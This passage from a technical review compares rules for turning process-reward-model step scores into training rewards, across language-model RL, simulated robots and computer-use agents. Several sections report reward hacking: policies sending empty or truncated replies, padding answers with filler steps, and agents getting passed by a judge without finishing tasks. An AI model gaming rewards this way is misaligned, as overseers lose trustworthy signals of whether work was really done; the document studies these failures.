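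*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports a similar problem in training PRMs rather than policies. It trains a PRM to predict the chance of an error at each point in a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer. Scoring the whole solution by the highest predicted chance follows the weakest-link principle exactly, but the PRM quickly learned to judge only the complete solution and gave uninformative scores to every earlier point. The paper instead uses weights much like PURE's, with a temperature that leaves every step some influence. Sound steps in wrong solutions share the blame if the temperature is too high, while a second mistake in the same solution has too little effect on training if it is too low.

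Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum can overemphasise detours. A low-scoring side track may matter little to the solution, yet it sets the reward for everything around it. Their alternative, step attention, calculates one score for the whole answer in three stages.

1. Each step gets a value Q, which is its PRM score plus a bonus for coming early: 1 for the first step, 0.71 for the second, 0.58 for the third and so on.
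2. For each step i, the method takes a weighted average of all the PRM scores, with the weight of step j proportional to exp(QᵢQⱼ/T) and T = 0.3.
3. It averages these results over the n steps and divides by ln(n + e), where e is about 2.72.

This rule gives more weight to steps with high scores, which moves the result towards the maximum. In the running example, the answer contains a mistake, but the second stage and the averaging still give 0.88, well above the plain mean of 0.725. Dividing by ln(4 + e) reduces this to 0.46. Correcting the mistake raises the reward by less than 0.01, while stopping after step two raises it to 0.57 and stopping after step one raises it to 0.69.

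An outcome reward limits the damage. Li's team combined rewards for format, correctness and step quality in the ratio 1:4:3. The step term can't exceed 0.76, so with those weights a correct answer in the right format always earns more than a wrong one. Between two correct answers, the rule usually gives a higher reward to the one with fewer steps. When every attempt fails, it can reward giving up early more than continuing.

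The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.7% to 36.7%, or by about two and a half problems out of 30, and cut its average answer from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.0%. Training capped answers at about 4,000 tokens, which probably accounts for some of the shortening.

Li and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with the minimum, mean and maximum step reward. Step attention was more accurate than all three, and the maximum hardly improved on the untrained model. Answers kept getting longer under the three simple rules but became shorter under step attention. The division by ln(n + e) favours fewer steps by itself, so the attention weights may not be what shortened the answers. The results also don't establish that step attention is better than PURE, because Li's team gave every token in an answer the same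 credit, while PURE withholds credit from the steps after the worst one.

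## Experiments that compare several rules side by side

Most of the failures described so far came from experiments with different models, scorers and baselines, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed. A cleaner test keeps the scorer fixed and changes only the rule. Few teams have done this during training. Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum, but Rahman and colleagues' four designs differed in more than the rule.

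### One scorer and four rules

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) trained OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions from GSM8K and MATH. In each of five runs, the policy received a single score at the last token of each answer and only a KL penalty at all other tokens. In four runs, the score was the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores from a PRM with 300 million parameters, trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. In the fifth, the score came from an outcome model trained on the same data to judge whether a solution contained any wrong step.

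| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Fell | Fell |
| Minimum | Fell | Fell |
| Product | Rose | Fell |
| Maximum | Rose by a third, the best result | Fell |
| Outcome model | No gain | Rose by 17–18%, the best result |

The percentages are relative to the accuracy before reinforcement learning, and they probably represent only a few problems. The MATH test had about 500 questions. If the starting accuracy were 10%, an 18% gain would mean nine more correct answers, with a sampling error of about seven. The real accuracies may well have been lower. A policy the team trained with the product rule on MATH questions alone solved 2.6% of MATH and 0.5% of GSM8K.

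The training settings also differed between rules. The batch size was 126 for the product, 144 for the average and the minimum, and 160 for the maximum. The learning rate of the model that estimates PPO's baseline was half as high for the maximum and the minimum as for the product and the average.

The team's cap of 0.7 on rewards may also have favoured the maximum. If the PRM scored most sound-looking steps above 0.7, nearly every answer would have contained at least one such step and earned the full 0.7. The maximum would then have barely distinguished between answers, and its run may have gone well partly because the reward had so little effect on the policy.

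Later experiments with larger models reversed this ranking. Cheng and colleagues got good results from training with the minimum reward until the policy learned to hack it, and Li and colleagues found that training with the maximum hardly improved on the untrained model.

### Minimum against mean on medical questions

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the minimum and the mean in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions without giving it any correct answers. A medical PRM scored each step, the lowest score became the reward, and a response without a readable answer received a reward of 0. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. Rewarding agreement with the model's own most frequent answer, a common method that also needs no labels, reached 67.1%.

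With the mean in place of the minimum, the PRM's reward climbed to its ceiling while accuracy fell, as dilution predicts.

This task suits the minimum rule unusually well, though. Cheng and colleagues' policy ended up sending empty replies, which this task rules out by giving a missing answer zero. Fan and colleagues also argue that the minimum can improve only when the weakest step improves. But truncating the reply or merging steps can also raise the minimum, and the format rule prevents neither.

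*PORTool* (2025) compares ways to value a step by combining the outcomes of several continuations from it. In training, always taking the best outcome worked better than always averaging, although a single lucky continuation could inflate a step's credit. Taking the maximum when the continuations clearly differed, and the average when they were nearly tied, worked best. Because the maximum is taken over alternative continuations and not over the steps of one answer, this comparison provides little evidence about padding.

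### A value equation for each rule

Simulated control allows a wider comparison, because the environment supplies exact rewards. Standard algorithms for the sum rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state s from the state s' that follows it:

V(s) = r + γV(s').

The agent can therefore learn from every move without waiting for the episode to end. Tang and colleagues replaced the addition with other updates. For the minimum, the equation becomes

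V(s) = min(r, V(s')).

To calculate the mean, the agent learns the number of steps still to come and their total reward, then divides the total by the number of steps. It needs both figures because a new reward changes an average over two steps much more than an average over twenty.

| Rule | Figure when the episode is over | Update for an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0 | r + γ × the later sum |
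| Minimum | +∞ | The lower of r and the later minimum |
| Discounted maximum | −∞ | The higher of r and γ × the later maximum |
| Mean | Count 0, total 0 | Count + 1, total + r |

The entry in the middle column determines what the agent gains by ending an episode. Under the sum, ending an episode is worth the same as collecting zero reward forever, which causes survival and termination bias. Under the minimum, ending it is worth infinity, because no later reward can lower the minimum.

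Tang and colleagues proved that such an equation has a single solution if the update shrinks the gap between any two estimates by a fixed factor. Discounting ensures this for the sum. If a state leads back to itself with a reward of 5 and γ is 0.99, V = 5 + 0.99V has only the solution 500. The undiscounted minimum doesn't always shrink the gap. For the same state, V = min(5, V) holds for 5, but also for 3 and −10, so an estimate that is too low could in principle persist.

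When rewards are random, the minimum rule gives different results depending on whether the rewards are averaged before or after taking the minimum. Suppose two steps each independently earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The lower of the two rewards averages 0.25, but the lower of the two average rewards is 0.5. Tang and colleagues maximised the minimum of the average rewards in their PPO experiment, which makes a risky path look safer than it is. The order makes no difference when rewards are summed.

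### What the robots did

The team then trained simulated robots with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and left the reward formulas unchanged. At each time step Ant, a four-legged robot, receives a bonus for staying upright and a reward for moving forward, minus penalties for effort and hard contact. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the body leaves a permitted range of heights. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has a similar reward without the contact penalty.

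| Rule | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Walked stably and efficiently | Did well on most measures |
| Discounted maximum | Ran too fast and rolled over | Moved too aggressively and lost its balance |
| Minimum | Stayed near the ground, hardly moved and collapsed early | Stopped using its motors and fell |
| Sum + maximum | Moved fast and unsteadily, with high rewards | Reached high peaks but sometimes fell |
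| Sum − variance | Moved steadily in long episodes, with lower rewards | Moved steadily, with slightly lower rewards |

An invented example shows why the minimum produced a robot that barely moved. Suppose lying still earns 1 per step, while walking earns 3 on most steps and 0.5 whenever a foot lands hard. One hard landing gives the whole walk a minimum of 0.5, so lying still scores higher. If the body then sinks too low and the episode ends, the minimum is still 1. This truncation closely resembles the empty replies of Cheng and colleagues' language model.

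The minimum worked better in Lunar Lander, where the agent must set a spacecraft down on a pad. The agent learned a cautious descent with fewer crashes, probably because a crash in Lunar Lander carries a large penalty, which sets the minimum, whereas the agent in Ant only stops receiving rewards when it collapses. Subtracting the variance failed in Lunar Lander because a good landing also brings an unusually large reward, which raises the variance. The agent avoided both crashing and landing well by staying in the air until the episode ended.

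These results come from four training runs per rule, which Tang and colleagues summarise mainly through charts and descriptions of sample runs. The comparison also favours the sum, because the designers of Ant and Hopper wrote their rewards to be added. In a portfolio task, the goal was the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by variability, rather than a sum. Training directly on that ratio gave 1.12 in later test years, compared with 0.48 for the better of two earlier methods. Results varied widely across five runs, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79.

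### Ranking finished answers

Comparisons of ranking rules are far more common, since they need no reinforcement learning. In Lightman and colleagues' test on 500 problems, whether the product or the minimum did better depended on a labelling choice. The product led by three problems when neutral steps counted as good, and the minimum led by two when they counted as bad.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested seven rules: the product, minimum, maximum, mean, last score, average of the odds, p/(1 − p), and average of the log-odds converted back into a probability. The two odds-based rules give extra weight to steps the PRM is nearly certain about. For the running example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the plain mean is 0.725 and the log-odds version is 0.77. Adding one filler step scored at 0.99 raises the plain mean to 0.78 and the log-odds version to 0.87, so a policy trained on the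 log-odds version would gain more from adding obvious remarks.

The best rule depended on how the scores were used. The minimum worked well for best-of-n selection, which takes the single highest-scoring solution, and the product worked well for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer.

The product's wider spread may explain this. Suppose three solutions reach answer A, each with five steps scored at 0.8, and two reach answer B, each with five steps scored at 0.95. Voting with the minimum picks A, by 2.4 to 1.9, but voting with the product picks B, by 1.55 to 0.98, because multiplying the step scores magnifies the difference between them. Best-of-n picks a solution for B under either rule.

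The best rule also depended on how the PRM was trained. Using the last step's score works better with automatically labelled PRMs than with human-labelled ones, and it also did much better with models trained on a mixture of step and outcome labels. *SPARE* (2025) got its best results from the last score too, while the minimum and the product of the step scores sometimes did worse than an outcome model. It links the disagreement between papers to differences in how they labelled steps.

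Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found that the source of the labels doesn't by itself determine which rule works best. They trained two PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, one on 101,000 examples and one on 197,000. They then used each PRM to choose among eight answers to every question in four sets of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Rule | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
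|---|---|---|
| Minimum, best of 8 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Last score, best of 8 | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimum, weighted voting | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Last score, weighted voting | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The rules were nearly tied for the first PRM. For the second, the minimum led by 1.2 points in best-of-8 selection and by 3.5 on olympiad problems. A majority vote without a PRM reached 68.7%, and a perfect selector would have reached 75.7%. Depending on the rule, the second PRM improved on the majority vote by 1.4 points or by only 0.2.

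*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that ranking answers by their maximum step score worked badly and that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The paper still uses the minimum, on the weakest-link principle. *Grounding the Score* compared five rules for choosing among eight answers to image-reasoning problems and found that the gains from ranking mostly did not depend on the rule.

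### Why a good ranking rule can train badly

The mean was slightly ahead in one of these ranking tests, but accuracy fell when Fan and colleagues trained on it. These results are compatible because a weakness in the rule affects ranking only if some of the existing answers exploit it.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that gets the highest score under the rule, such as a string of safe filler steps. If the ranker chooses among eight answers per question, fewer than 1% of questions will have such an answer. In training, the trick gets an above-average reward whenever it appears, and the update makes it more likely. If each update raises its odds by 10%, it appears in 93% of answers after 100 updates.

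Ranking a very large pool of answers is closer to training. With 1,860 answers per question, as in Lightman and colleagues' test, 84% of questions would have at least one answer that uses the trick. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that weighted voting did better than best-of-n, and suggests that best-of-n may have over-optimised an imperfect scorer. To win a weighted vote, a single answer with an inflated score has to outweigh the combined scores of all the others.

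Ranking also uses only the order of the scores, while training uses their size. The product of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms always rank answers identically, so no ranking test can distinguish them. But when an answer's product rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its reward rises by only 0.01 under the product and by 0.69 under the sum. A policy trained on the product therefore gains very little reward for improving its worst answers.

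An example in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* shows how far training can change a model's writing. The problem is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before PPO, the model explained its work in full sentences. Afterwards it wrote seven short lines, most of them beginning with "So". Both versions gave 6 instead of 864, because neither converted feet to inches. Accuracy in this setting rose from 19.8% to as much as 29.4%, so the change in style was not harmful overall. But a PRM trained on one style of solution must then judge another, and tests on the old solutions don't measure how well it does that.

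Training with a PRM can also improve accuracy more than using it to rank answers. Fan and colleagues compared their trained policy, which didn't use the PRM after training, with the untrained model when the same PRM chose among its answers. The trained policy was more accurate with the same number of samples per question.

### Step scores for computer-use agents

A designer can also keep the step scores but change whether each step receives its own. *SeekJudge* made this comparison with agents that operate a computer. In its standard version, the reward for an attempt with N steps is

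R = the score for the whole attempt + 2 × (the sum of the step scores)/N,

and every step of the attempt gets the same advantage. The alternative gives step k the reward R + 2 × its own score, then compares it with all the steps in eight attempts at the same task. The table shows how many percentage points this added to success on test tasks for two models.

| Model | Chrome | Impress (slides) | Operating system | Average |
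|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

Giving each step separate credit brought no consistent gain. The two large changes on operating-system tasks were in opposite directions. They are hard to attribute to noise between runs, because repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points. But each domain had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so a few tasks that suit one model can change the average substantially.

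The standard reward already includes the mean step score, so the result doesn't show that step scores are useless. In a test with UI-TARS on slide-editing tasks, success was 33.6% with the whole-attempt score alone and 38.8% with the mean step score added. A yes-or-no verdict from the same judge, the simplest reward, gave 35.9%, so the combined reward was about 3 points better in this one domain.

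The team also checked how far the agents learned to get passed by the judge without completing the task. Over 75 training steps with Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of attempts that SeekJudge passed rose by 13.7 points, while the share that passed the environment's own rule-based checks rose by 9.5 points. With CUAJudge, an earlier judge that gives one yes-or-no verdict and no step scores, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rule-based pass rate by 5.1. CUAJudge has no step scores to combine, so only the judge's own errors could have produced this larger gap.
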